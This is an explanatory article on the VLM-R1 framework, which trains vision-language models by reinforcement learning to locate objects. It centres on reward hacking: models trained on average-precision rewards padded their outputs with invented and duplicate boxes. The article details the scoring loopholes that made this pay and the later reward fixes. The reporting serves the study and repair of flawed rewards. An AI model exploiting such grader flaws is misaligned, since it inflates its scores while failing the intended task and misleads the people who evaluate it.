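# VLM-R1: reinforcement learning for visual grounding and object detection, and how its detection reward was hacked

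## What VLM-R1 is and how it trains a model to draw boxes

VLM-R1 is an open-source framework for training vision-language models by reinforcement learning. The name also refers to the experiments its makers ran with it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and writes text. Many VLMs can also locate objects by writing their coordinates. If a user asks where the dog is, the model writes four numbers, which are the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners of a box around the dog. VLM-R1 scores these boxes automatically and trains the model to produce higher-scoring ones.

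OmAI Lab, a developer of multimodal models, built the framework with researchers at Zhejiang University. The lab released the code on 15 February 2025 and the technical report, *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), on 11 April. The report starts from a result in text-only AI. A month before the code release, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published DeepSeek-R1, a language model with strong reasoning skills. As *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes, the company trained the model on mathematics, coding and logic problems with rewards that a simple program could compute, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. For these problems, the company avoided learned reward models, which are neural networks that grade answers, because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the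 reward while failing at the intended task.

Shen and colleagues observed that many vision datasets have the same kind of checkable answer. Human annotators have already drawn the correct box, so a program can measure how well the model's box matches it without using a second network. A reward computed by rule can still have flaws, and the one for object detection needed to be fixed.

The team also had in mind a performance gap between VLMs and specialist detectors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the VLM that most of the experiments start from, has 3.75 billion parameters, while Grounding DINO, a specialist detector that accepts text prompts, has 341 million. On ODinW, a benchmark of object detection "in the wild", Grounding DINO scored 55.0 and the VLM 37.5. These scores are mean average precision (mAP), which summarizes precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) over levels of recall (the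 share of true boxes found), then averages over object categories and degrees of strictness. Larger versions of the VLM also trailed Grounding DINO. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the source of these scores, gives 37.3 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 43.1 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The gap was much smaller for finding a single object from a phrase. On RefCOCO, the standard benchmark for that task, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 89.1 and Grounding DINO 90.6.

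These numbers are from early 2025. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives ODinW scores of 36.0 to 48.2 for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the gap in detection has narrowed but not closed. On RefCOCO the order has reversed, at least under the scoring in *GroundAnything* (2026), which gives Grounding DINO 51.19 and Qwen3-VL-4B 92.09. Those scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and also penalizes surplus boxes, so they can't be compared with the 2025 ones.

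### Two tasks and a measure of overlap

VLM-R1's main experiments cover two tasks. In referring expression comprehension (REC), the model must return a box around the one region that a phrase describes. In open-vocabulary detection (OVD), it must find every instance of each object named in free text, and some of those objects may be absent from the image. Shen and colleagues chose these tasks because the output looks the same in both but OVD is harder. A REC answer always has one box, while in OVD the model must also work out how many boxes to write and which label goes with each.

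In an example from OmAI Lab's blog, the image shows a tennis court and the prompt lists eight descriptions, including "person playing tennis with a racket", "white swan in the water" and "incomplete apple". The trained model returns three boxes. Two have identical coordinates because the same person matches two descriptions, one of a person playing tennis and one of a person wearing a hat. The third box marks the racket. The model returns no boxes for the other five descriptions.

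Both tasks measure how good a box is by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the true box stretches from (100, 100) to (300, 300) and the model's box from (150, 100) to (350, 300), each covers 40,000 square pixels. They overlap in a strip 150 pixels wide and 200 high, or 30,000 square pixels, so together they cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000. The IoU is 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.6. REC benchmarks usually count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one would count as correct.

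The usual way to teach a VLM such a task is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce correct answers token by token (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word fragment or a digit). Its weakness for boxes is that the training loss compares only text and ignores geometry. If the true coordinate is 300, then 310 and 900 each have one wrong digit, but 310 barely moves the box, while 900 may move it far across the image. An IoU reward reflects that difference. Shen and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with SFT throughout.

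### The datasets

| Dataset | Task | Use in VLM-R1 | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg | REC | Training, and in-domain test on separate images | Phrases that pick out an object by its position or appearance |
| RefGTA | REC | Out-of-domain test in the first release | Referring expressions from outside the RefCOCO family |
| LISA-Grounding | REC | Out-of-domain test in the technical report | Phrases that call for reasoning or outside knowledge |
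| D³ (Description Detection Dataset) | OVD | Training | Free-form descriptions, with every instance labelled and some objects absent |
| COCO_filtered | OVD | Test | COCO validation data without categories that have more than 10 boxes |
| OVDEval | OVD | Test | Nine sub-datasets on matters such as proper names, position, relationships and negation |

An out-of-domain test uses examples that differ in kind from the training data. For REC, the difference is in what the phrase requires of the model. A RefCOCO phrase mentions where something is or what it looks like, while one LISA-Grounding example requires the model to know what a goalkeeper does in soccer and then find the goalkeeper. The instructions in OmAI Lab's *VLM-R1* repository from February 2025 name RefGTA as the out-of-domain set. The lab later found that its first SFT runs had used a mismatched pixel setting, and repeated the study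 with what it called more complex out-of-domain data.

For detection, the lab first trained on COCO, the most popular detection dataset, whose 80 categories are short labels like "person" and "car". Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning led to any improvement, and the lab guessed that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had already learned what COCO could teach it. The lab then switched to D³, which has longer descriptions. During training, Shen and colleagues randomly mixed in one to three descriptions from other images so that the model would regularly be asked to find things that were not in the image.

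The lab says it filtered COCO because VLMs tend to miss objects in crowded scenes, so the filter removes cases where VLMs do worst. OVDEval, the other detection test, contains hard negatives, which are labels that are close to something in the image but wrong. The technical report tests on OVDEval, but in *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), the lab's post about its detection experiments, many of the runs train on OVDEval and test on COCO.

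### One training step

Each training step begins with an image and a question. For REC, the prompt is a request for "the bounding box coordinates of the region this sentence describes", followed by the phrase and a fixed instruction to write the thinking between one pair of tags and the final answer between another. The model then answers the same question N times. It samples each token from its own probabilities, so the answers differ, and some boxes fit better than others.

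A program now gives each answer two rewards. The accuracy reward for REC is simply the IoU:

$$R_{acc}(q, o) = \mathrm{IoU}(b^*, f_{rec}(o))$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ the model's full answer, $b^*$ the true box, and $f_{rec}$ a function that extracts the predicted box from the text. The format reward is 1 if the answer has the right tags and a box of four numbers in the required notation, and 0 otherwise. VLM-R1 follows DeepSeek-AI in adding the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. Neither reward depends on the content of the thinking, so a sensible argument and a silly one get the same reward if they lead to the same box.

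The method that turns these rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good answer from a merely average one. GRPO drops this network and uses the average of the N answers as the yardstick. Each answer's advantage is its distance from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

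$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

For example, a group of four answers, all in the correct format, might have IoUs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The format reward adds 1 to each, which doesn't change the advantages. The mean IoU is 0.45 and the population standard deviation is about 0.335, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

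The format reward strongly affects the total, so a model has to get the format right before a more accurate box can help it much. If the answer with the IoU of 0.9 had left out the thinking tags, the four totals would be 0.9, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0. That answer has the best box in the group, but its advantage would be about −1.10, the lowest of the four.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes each advantage depend only on the answer's relative standing within its group. Four boxes with IoUs of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 would therefore have exactly the same advantages as the four in the first example. When every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. That can happen in REC when the object is so hard to find that every box misses it, since any box that doesn't overlap the true one scores 0, however close it is. *Rewarding the Unlikely*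 (2025) describes the same effect when all or none of the samples solve a problem, and works around it by collecting samples with nonzero advantage until there are enough for an update.

The update itself maximizes this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\min\big(s_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right], \qquad s_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

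The ratio $s_i$ compares the probability of answer $o_i$ under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the version that wrote the answer, $\pi_{old}$. Raising the probability of an answer with positive advantage increases the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, where the clip removes any further gain. A matching limit at $1-\varepsilon$ applies to answers with negative advantage. These limits keep a few samples from changing the model too much. (Shen and colleagues print the two limits in reverse order, evidently by mistake; the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has them as above.) The clip has little effect in VLM-R1's own runs because each batch of answers is used for a single update, and at that moment the two versions of the model are still the same, so the ratio is 1.

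*DeepSeekMath* applies the formula to each token, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. So although no reward measures the quality of the thinking, training makes the words in it more or less likely along with the box that follows them.

The last term is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the model it started from, $\pi_{ref}$. GRPO estimates the distance as

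$$D_{KL} = \frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the trained model has come to give some piece of text twice its original probability, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1, or about 0.19. With a weight β of 0.04 that subtracts less than 0.01 from the objective. The penalty acts as a light leash, and with β at 0 the leash is gone.

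### Settings and software

For REC, Shen and colleagues sampled N = 8 answers per question at a temperature of 0.9 (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), with β = 0.04 and a learning rate of 1e-6, for two passes through the data. SFT used the same learning rate. For OVD they changed only β, to 0. *DeepSeekMath* used the same learning rate and the same β as REC, but sampled 64 answers per question. For R1, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 and used a much weaker penalty of 0.001. Sampling only eight answers makes the group's average reward a noisier baseline for judging each one.

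The code extends Open-R1, an open-source project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in language models. One script prepares the data and contains the reward functions, which users can replace with their own. A second runs the training, with GRPO as the only available algorithm. The VLM Module connects the trainer to the model. Each family of VLMs needs prompts in a different layout, and the module handles these differences through a common interface, so supporting a new model requires a new module but no changes to the trainer. It supported the Qwen models first, and InternVL, another open family, from 13 March 2025. Users can train all the weights, freeze the part of the network that processes images, or use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, using far less memory.

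*Visual-RFT* (2025), which Shen and colleagues identify as the closest parallel work to VLM-R1, also combined GRPO with an IoU reward for detection.

### Later use

Other groups have trained models with the VLM-R1 framework. In *GUI-G²*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find buttons and other elements on computer screens. They kept VLM-R1's eight samples, learning rate and β of 0.04, but wrote a new reward. Earlier work on this problem had mostly given 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. One part of the new reward falls along a bell curve as the distance between the centers of the predicted box and the target grows, and the curve is wider for larger targets. For a button 100 pixels wide, a prediction 50 pixels off to the side scores about 0.61 on this part, and one 100 pixels off scores about 0.14. If the predicted box were the same size as the button, a plain IoU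 reward would be 0 at 100 pixels, because the two would no longer overlap. A second part of the reward measures how well the predicted region covers the target. The trained model reached 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark for this task.

*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, June 2026) borrowed VLM-R1's reward to train a model to draw a box, look at it on the image and correct it over several rounds. The first reward they tried had six components, for things like improvement and efficiency, with 15 adjustable parameters. Training was unstable, partly because the components worked against one another. Citing VLM-R1 as the inspiration, they replaced it with the IoU of the final box plus 0.1 times the share of boxes that a program could read, and training became stable. But the trained model's corrections lowered its accuracy, from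 79.4% of boxes right when it kept its first attempt to 73.9% when it used its last correction. Tripathy and Krishnan also credit VLM-R1 with showing that a pure IoU reward beats hand-designed composites for REC. That claim goes further than the evidence, because Shen and colleagues' VLM-R1 report compares rewards for detection, not REC.

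## Why the detection reward paid for too many boxes

IoU is enough to score the single box in a REC answer, but a detection answer is a list of boxes, so its score has to account for boxes that are right, wrong or missing. OmAI Lab's first detection rewards were two versions of average precision (AP), the standard score for such lists. Models trained on them wrote far too many boxes and were worse at detection than the untrained model.

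This is a case of reward hacking. Shen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze in which an agent earns 1 point for each step and 100 for getting out. An agent that walks in circles forever earns more than one that leaves, so training for points produces an agent that never leaves. A model can hack its reward without intending to cheat, because GRPO makes higher-scoring answers more likely regardless of how they earned the score. If extra boxes never lower the score and occasionally raise it, the model will learn to list more of them.

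### How average precision works

The lab computed its rewards with the official COCO evaluation code, which Piotr Dollar and Tsung-Yi Lin wrote in 2015. For one category, say "dog", the program works in four steps:

1. It sorts the predicted dog boxes by confidence, highest first. Confidence is a number that a detector attaches to each box to express how sure it is.
2. It goes down the list and pairs each box with the true dog box it overlaps most, as long as the IoU reaches a set threshold and no earlier box has taken that dog. A box with a partner is a true positive. Any other box is a false positive, including a second box on the same dog.
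3. After each box, it computes precision and recall for the list so far.
4. For each of 101 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, it takes the best precision that the list achieves at that recall or higher. Levels that the list never reaches get 0. AP is the average of the 101 values.

Suppose an image has two dogs and the model returns three boxes, in ranked order: a correct box on the first dog, a duplicate of it, and a correct box on the second dog. Precision after each box is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and recall is 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The 51 recall levels up to 0.5 get a precision of 1, and the 50 levels above it get 2/3. AP is (51 + 33.3) / 101, or about 0.83.

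AP50 is AP with the IoU threshold at 0.5. The stricter mAP averages over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and over categories. If an image has one object and the model's only box has an IoU of 0.62 with it, AP50 is 1.0, but mAP is 0.3 because the box passes only three of the ten thresholds. The lab started with AP50 because exact coordinates are hard for VLMs to predict and it wanted a more lenient reward.

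AP suits detectors that produce many candidate boxes with different confidences. It measures how well a detector ranks correct boxes above wrong ones, and the user later picks a confidence cutoff and discards the boxes below it. A VLM that writes its boxes as text doesn't rank them this way, so the user sees every box it lists.

### Boxes for absent objects are free

The first loophole is in how the code treats categories that have no true box. The code first sets every category's precision to −1, then fills in real values only for categories with at least one true box. The final average leaves out every −1. This is reasonable because recall is undefined when there is nothing to find.

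The rule does little harm when researchers score a whole dataset. The code pools the boxes from all images before ranking them, and each category normally appears in some of the images, so false boxes can lower the score. If a model draws a cat box in each of ten images, and the only real cat is in the box ranked fifth, precision at that box is 1/5 and AP for cats is 0.2.

A training reward, however, scores one answer about one image, so any category absent from that image drops out of the average over categories, along with all the boxes the model drew for it. VLM-R1's training prompts deliberately include objects that are not in the image.

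Suppose a prompt asks for a dog, a frisbee, a cat and a car, and the image contains only the dog and the frisbee. The model draws an accurate box around each of them and adds eight invented cats and cars. AP is 1 for both the dog and the frisbee, and the code skips the other two categories, so mAP is 1.0. An answer with just the two accurate boxes would get the same reward. In GRPO the two answers would have the same advantage, so training wouldn't favor the one without the invented boxes.

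The reward also encourages guessing. Suppose the model has found the dog and the frisbee but can't tell whether a blurry shape is a cat. Drawing a box for a cat doesn't lower the reward if there is no cat. If there is one, leaving it out gives that category an AP of 0 and lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.67, while a good guess keeps it at 1.0. The best policy is therefore to draw a box for every label in the prompt. Shen and colleagues attribute the hacking to this incentive.

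### False boxes at the end of the list are free

The second loophole affects objects that are in the image. A VLM doesn't output confidence scores, so VLM-R1 assigned every box a confidence of 1, which left all the boxes tied in rank. AP is calculated from the ranking, so the result depends on how the code breaks ties.

Dollar and Lin's code sorts the boxes with the "mergesort" option in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. According to NumPy's documentation, this is the same method as its "stable" option, which keeps equal values in their original order. The maintainers of *pycocotools*, the Python package for the COCO code, say they change its behavior only to fix bugs. So among boxes with equal values, the first one the program receives ranks first, and if the boxes arrive in the order the model wrote them, that order decides the score.

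In the example with two dogs, the order correct, duplicate, correct gave an AP of 0.83. If the model writes both correct boxes before the duplicate, AP is 1.0, because recall reaches 1 at a precision of 1 before the duplicate is counted. Adding fifty more duplicates at the end would leave AP at 1.0, while a false box at the start of the list would lower it to 0.67. How much a false box lowers AP therefore depends on how many correct boxes come after it, and a false box after the last correct one doesn't lower AP at all.

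If the model has missed a dog, extra boxes at the end can only help, because one of them may land on the dog. The code also keeps at most 100 boxes per category in each image and discards the rest without a penalty.

Shen and colleagues describe only the first loophole. The second follows from the code and the constant confidence, and it helps explain an example they print from a model trained without a penalty for surplus boxes. The model's answer repeats both wrong and correct boxes many times and still gets a fairly high mAP. The first loophole can't explain why the copies of correct boxes go unpenalized, because their labels are in the image and the code doesn't skip them. An exact copy can't raise AP either, so here the reward merely failed to discourage the repetition.

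### What happened in training

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on D³ with each of the two rewards. The table compares the resulting models with the untrained one. Precision and recall are for COCO_filtered at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the OVDEval score is that benchmark's own variant of AP.

| Model | COCO_filtered mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
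| Trained with AP50 as reward | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| Trained with mAP as reward | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |

Precision fell by about 10 points with either reward. Recall also fell slightly, so the extra boxes didn't find more objects. A model that has learned to draw a box for every label scores badly on COCO, because the prompt always lists all 80 categories and most images contain only a few. On OVDEval, scores fell in seven of the eight sub-datasets that the paper lists. Logo detection dropped from 26.5 to 13.8 with the AP50 reward and 15.2 with the mAP reward. Only the score for relationships between objects rose, from 13.1 to 17.0 with AP50 and 15.9 with mAP.

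These are single runs, but the cause is fairly clear, because adding a penalty for surplus boxes to the mAP reward turned the losses into gains. OmAI Lab's March 2025 blog post also reports the gap between reward and performance that defines reward hacking. The model quickly reached high AP50 scores in training, but its mAP in evaluation stayed disappointing. Part of that gap may arise because AP50 accepts loosely fitting boxes. The post gives an OVDEval average of 12.0 before the fix, while the technical report gives 21.46. Neither explains the difference, but both figures are below the untrained model's.

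The model's answers also grew longer during training, most sharply with AP50 as the reward and no KL penalty (β = 0). AP50 may have made the problem worse because a rough guess is more likely to pass a single low threshold.

Setting β to 0 is an ordinary choice. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library that trains language models with GRPO and other methods, gives 0 as the default and cites several studies in which the penalty was not essential. But the penalty slightly discourages drift from the original model, which usually writes short lists, so removing it left nothing to offset the flaw in the reward.

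The penalty alone didn't prevent long answers, though. In an earlier run, which *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* describes, the lab trained on COCO with mAP as the reward and had not yet tried setting β to 0. The number of answers with 3,000 tokens or more rose from 281 for the untrained model to 534, while SFT reduced it to 238. Among the remaining answers, the average length rose from 140 tokens to 241, compared with 192 after SFT. The lab suspected that the model was "hacking" the reward with more boxes. Token counts can't settle that, since the format reward also requires written thinking, which takes up tokens of its own. Detection scores hardly moved in this run, from 23.7 to 23.5 on COCO_filtered. (The untrained model scores 14.2 in the technical report, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

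Shen and colleagues compared rewards only on the 3-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether a larger one would have exploited AP as much. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that scored only the form of the answer and favored refusal. The share of answers that hacked the reward fell from 42.6% with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% with 32 billion. Even so, a judge model rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse than the same model's answers after SFT alone.

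### A flaw that the lab had already met in evaluation

Two years before the VLM-R1 report, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote about AP's tolerance of surplus boxes in *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?*, which introduced the OVDEval benchmark and described what they called the "Inflated AP Problem". Five of the eight people who wrote that paper also worked on the VLM-R1 report.

One example from Yao and colleagues is an image with a red car and a blue car. A model that can find cars but can't tell their colors draws two boxes on each car, one with each label. For "red car", one of the two boxes is right, so precision is 0.5 at full recall, and the same holds for "blue car". Yao and colleagues put the mAP at 0.5, even though the model can't match either description to the right car. The COCO code can score it higher, because it gives a category 0.5 if the wrong box ranks first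 but 1.0 if the right one does.

The problem arises because AP scores each label separately and doesn't check whether two labels on the same object contradict each other. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), a later paper on detection with negated descriptions, gives the example of a model that labels the same dog both "outdoor dog led by rope" and "dog not led by ropes outside".

Yao and colleagues' remedy, NMS-AP, adds a step before the usual calculation. For each true box, the program collects all predictions that overlap it with an IoU above 0.5, whatever their labels. It then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), a standard procedure that keeps only the most confident of several overlapping boxes. If the most confident box has the wrong label, NMS removes the correctly labeled one and the model gets no credit for that object.

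The change lowered scores sharply on fine-grained descriptions. Grounding DINO's score for relationships fell from 35.30 under AP to 10.70 under NMS-AP, and the score of GLIP, another detector that accepts text prompts, fell from 33.20 to 10.00. On ordinary COCO categories, where labels seldom compete for the same object, Grounding DINO lost less than 3 points. The detector Detic lost less than 1 point on average over the whole benchmark because it already removes overlapping boxes internally.

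In 2023, surplus boxes distorted the scores of detectors that had already been trained. VLM-R1 used AP as the training reward, and the model learned to produce more surplus boxes. Using NMS-AP as the reward would not have solved this. NMS-AP uses confidence to choose between overlapping boxes, but a VLM's boxes all have the same confidence. It also removes only boxes that overlap a true one, so a box labeled "cat" on an empty patch of grass would remain, and the COCO code would still skip it when computing the score.

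## The fixes: counting boxes, matching boxes and limiting length

OmAI Lab repaired the reward by multiplying mAP by a factor that shrinks when the model writes more boxes than the image contains. Shen and colleagues call the result odLength:

$$R_{acc}(q, o) = \min\left(1, \frac{L_{gt}}{L_{pred}}\right) \cdot \mathrm{mAP}(b_{pred}, b_{gt})$$

Here $L_{gt}$ is the number of true boxes and $L_{pred}$ is the number of boxes in the model's answer. $L_{pred}$ includes every box, whatever its label or place in the list, so a box for an absent object, which the COCO code skips, can now lower the reward. So can a duplicate at the end of the list.

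In the example with a dog and a frisbee, the answer with two accurate boxes and eight invented ones still has an mAP of 1.0, but the factor of 2/10 reduces its reward to 0.2. An answer with only the two accurate boxes keeps its reward of 1.0, so if both answers are in the same GRPO group, training favors the shorter answer.

### When guessing pays

The factor also changes when drawing a box for a doubtful object is worthwhile. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to the dog and the frisbee and probability p to a cat, and its cat box would fit perfectly if there were a cat.

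| Reward | Choice | Cat present | Cat absent | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mAP | Draw the cat box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain mAP | Leave it out | 2/3 | 1 | 1 − p/3 |
| odLength | Draw the cat box | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 + p/3 |
| odLength | Leave it out | 2/3 | 1 | 1 − p/3 |

With plain mAP, drawing the box is better for any p above 0. With odLength, it is better only if 2/3 + p/3 is greater than 1 − p/3, which means p must exceed 0.5. The threshold stays at 0.5 if the model is certain of five or ten objects instead of two, as long as each object belongs to its own category.

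If a box would fit loosely, the object must be more likely to be there for drawing the box to increase the expected reward. If the cat box would have an IoU of 0.62, it would earn an AP of only 0.3 for that category, and the expected reward for drawing it would be 2/3 + p/10. The threshold for p then rises to about 0.77. Because VLMs often get coordinates slightly wrong, odLength can favor leaving out objects that are more likely than not to be there.

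### The effect on detection

With the new reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's mAP on COCO_filtered rose to 21.1, compared with 11.8 when plain mAP was the reward. Its OVDEval score rose from under 22 to 31.01. Only the reward differed between these runs. Precision on COCO_filtered rose by about 21 points and recall by 10.5, so the model found more objects while drawing fewer useless boxes. One likely reason is that once padding lowered the reward, drawing better boxes was the main remaining way to raise it.

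OmAI Lab's March 2025 post gives other figures for the same fix, with scores rising from 11.4 to 18.8 on COCO_filtered and from 12.0 to 30.2 on OVDEval. The post's results table lists 21.1 and 31.01 for the final model, so the lower figures may come from an earlier run. Both sets of figures show a large gain, but its size differs, especially on OVDEval, where it is about 18 points in the post and about 10 in the other set.

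Shen and colleagues warn that penalizing surplus boxes can slightly reduce recall, because the model becomes more cautious. Their own results don't show a reduction. Recall on COCO_filtered rose at all three model sizes, though by less than precision:

| Model size | Precision, untrained → trained | Recall, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 56.06 → 67.34 | 33.79 → 43.84 |
| 7 billion | 54.73 → 74.46 | 33.36 → 41.20 |
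| 32 billion | 57.26 → 74.04 | 47.58 → 48.67 |

COCO_filtered largely excludes crowded scenes, where a cautious model would have the most objects to miss, so the warning could still be right for those scenes. The recall gain also shrinks to about one point in the largest model.

The precision figures for the smallest model are also uncertain. The technical report's text and the March post give 57.57 for the trained model, but the report's tables give 67.34. By the post's figures, precision rose by 6.6 points and recall by 10.8, which reverses the pattern at that size.

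### What a count leaves open

odLength compares two totals and doesn't check which boxes make up the surplus. If an image has five dogs and the model has found three, it can add two more boxes without lowering the factor, since 5/5 is 1. They could be copies of the dogs it has already found, or cats on an empty patch of grass. As long as they come after the correct boxes, mAP doesn't fall either. Both of the loopholes in plain mAP therefore remain open until the list reaches the true length.

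Beyond that point, the penalty for an extra box depends on how many objects the image contains. One extra box halves the reward if there is one true box, but lowers it by only about 5% if there are twenty. If none of the boxes is right, mAP is 0 and the factor has no effect, so one wrong box and fifty wrong boxes get the same reward.

The formula also doesn't work for an image that contains none of the requested objects. The model is prompted to answer "None" in that case, but with no true or predicted boxes, the factor is 0/0 and mAP has no categories to average. A correct "None" needs a separate reward rule, which Shen and colleagues' report doesn't give.

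### The lab's other rewards

In *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs*, the lab describes a different approach, which drops AP and scores the boxes directly. The program repeatedly takes the predicted box and true box with the highest IoU and pairs them, until no acceptable pairs are left. If the labels differ, it sets the IoU to 0. This reward, called weighted_sum, is a weighted average of how well the boxes fit and how complete the detection is:

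$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{miss rate} + \text{false alarm rate}}{2}$$

A false box now counts against the answer wherever it appears in the list and whatever its label, but the penalty is mild. If the false alarm rate is the share of predicted boxes with no match, the answer with two correct boxes and eight invented ones has a miss rate of 0 and a false alarm rate of 0.8, so its completeness is 0.6. An answer that misses nothing can't have a completeness below 0.5, however many false boxes it adds.

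The lab then added two rewards based on the text of the answer. The cosine reward, which the lab adapted from a study of long reasoning in language models, favors shorter responses when the answer is right and longer ones when it is wrong, to encourage further exploration. This suits detection poorly, because most answers are partly right and a correct list of ten objects must be longer than a list of one. The repetition reward penalizes repeated sequences among the elements of the parsed list of boxes.

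The lab tested the combinations on COCO_pos_3, a set of COCO images with at most 10 boxes each:

| Reward | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP50 | 27.1 | 70.17 | 58.05 |
| AP | 27.4 | 71.11 | 57.86 |
| weighted_sum | 27.5 | 71.32 | 57.72 |
| weighted_sum + cosine | 29.3 | 76.95 | 59.11 |
| weighted_sum + cosine + repetition | 28.8 | 77.08 | 57.98 |

The first three rewards score within half a point of one another, which is too close to rank them from one run each. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* nevertheless concludes from a single comparison that AP "consistently outperforms" AP50. The cosine reward made a clearer difference, adding 1.8 points of mAP and more than 5 of precision. The repetition reward barely changed precision and lowered recall by about a point, which the lab attributed to the model becoming too conservative.

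These models trained on OVDEval, so their scores can't be compared with the 31.01 the odLength model scored on OVDEval after training on D³. AP and AP50 also look almost harmless here. Several sample prompts from these experiments ask for a single object that is in the image, such as "plastic chair". Such prompts have no absent labels to guess at, which may have limited the hacking.

As a side effect, the cosine reward cut the model's written thinking, sometimes to a single word or number. In one sample, the model writes only "4" as its thinking before boxing four plastic chairs. In another, it writes only "image". Since no reward depends on the content of the thinking, cutting it is an easy way to shorten a response.

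### Matching predictions to objects

Later projects also moved from AP to direct matching. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of predicted and true boxes with the highest total IoU, then divided that total by the number of predicted boxes. Each true box can have only one partner, so a duplicate adds nothing to the total but increases the divisor. The answer with eight invented boxes would get 2/10, or 0.2, the same as with odLength.

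Dividing by the number of predictions creates the opposite problem, because missing an object costs nothing. If an image has twenty dogs and the model draws one perfect box, the average is 1.0. Yu and colleagues therefore combined this location reward with others, including one for the number of objects, based on F1, and a penalty for missed objects. They added them one at a time in a test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 10,000 COCO images:

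| Reward, in addition to format | AP on COCO | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Location (IoU) | 18.8 | 25.3 |
| + classification | 20.2 | 27.3 |
| + F1 | 27.6 | 42.0 |
| + penalty for missed objects | 28.1 | 42.0 |

The F1 term had by far the largest effect, as one would expect if the models without it were leaving objects out. Yu and colleagues don't give a formula for the term, so its exact penalty for an extra box is unknown. Their test score, AP, also doesn't fully show the term's effect on extra boxes, since AP can stay high when a model adds false boxes at the end of its list. The matching method mattered too. In their full setup, pairing boxes by list order instead of using the best pairing lowered AP from 31.9 to 23.5.

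*HOI-R1* (Chen, Xiong and Yanai, 2025) explicitly checks for duplicates. The task is to detect interactions between people and objects, so each item in the answer contains a box for a person, a box for an object, and labels for the object and the action. The program compares each pair of boxes with the earlier pairs and gives an item no further reward if it finds a duplicate, meaning an overlap with an IoU above 0.5. As printed, the rule requires both the person and the object to be new. If a woman is riding a bicycle and holding a phone, only one of the two interactions would count, because her box appears in both items.

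An invented pair in a new part of the image passes this check, and its effect differs across the parts of the reward. Chen and colleagues divide the label scores by the number of true or predicted items, whichever is larger, so two correct items among ten score 0.2. The format score has the same divisor, but every well-formed item adds to it, including an invented one. They divide the IoU score by the true count alone, so extra pairs never lower it and may raise it by chance. This training and a supervised stage together more than doubled Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on the task, but one can't tell from that result how much the duplicate rule contributed.

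### A reward based on F1, and duplicates after supervised training

Jiang (2026), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, presents Rex-Omni, a VLM that detects objects, points to them and reads text. Its detection reward has a simple form. For each true box, the program finds the predicted box with the highest IoU. It credits that IoU if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If S is the sum of these credits, n the number of true boxes and m the number of predicted ones, recall is S/n and precision is S/m. The reward is their F1 score, which simplifies (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) to

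$$r = \frac{2S}{m + n}$$

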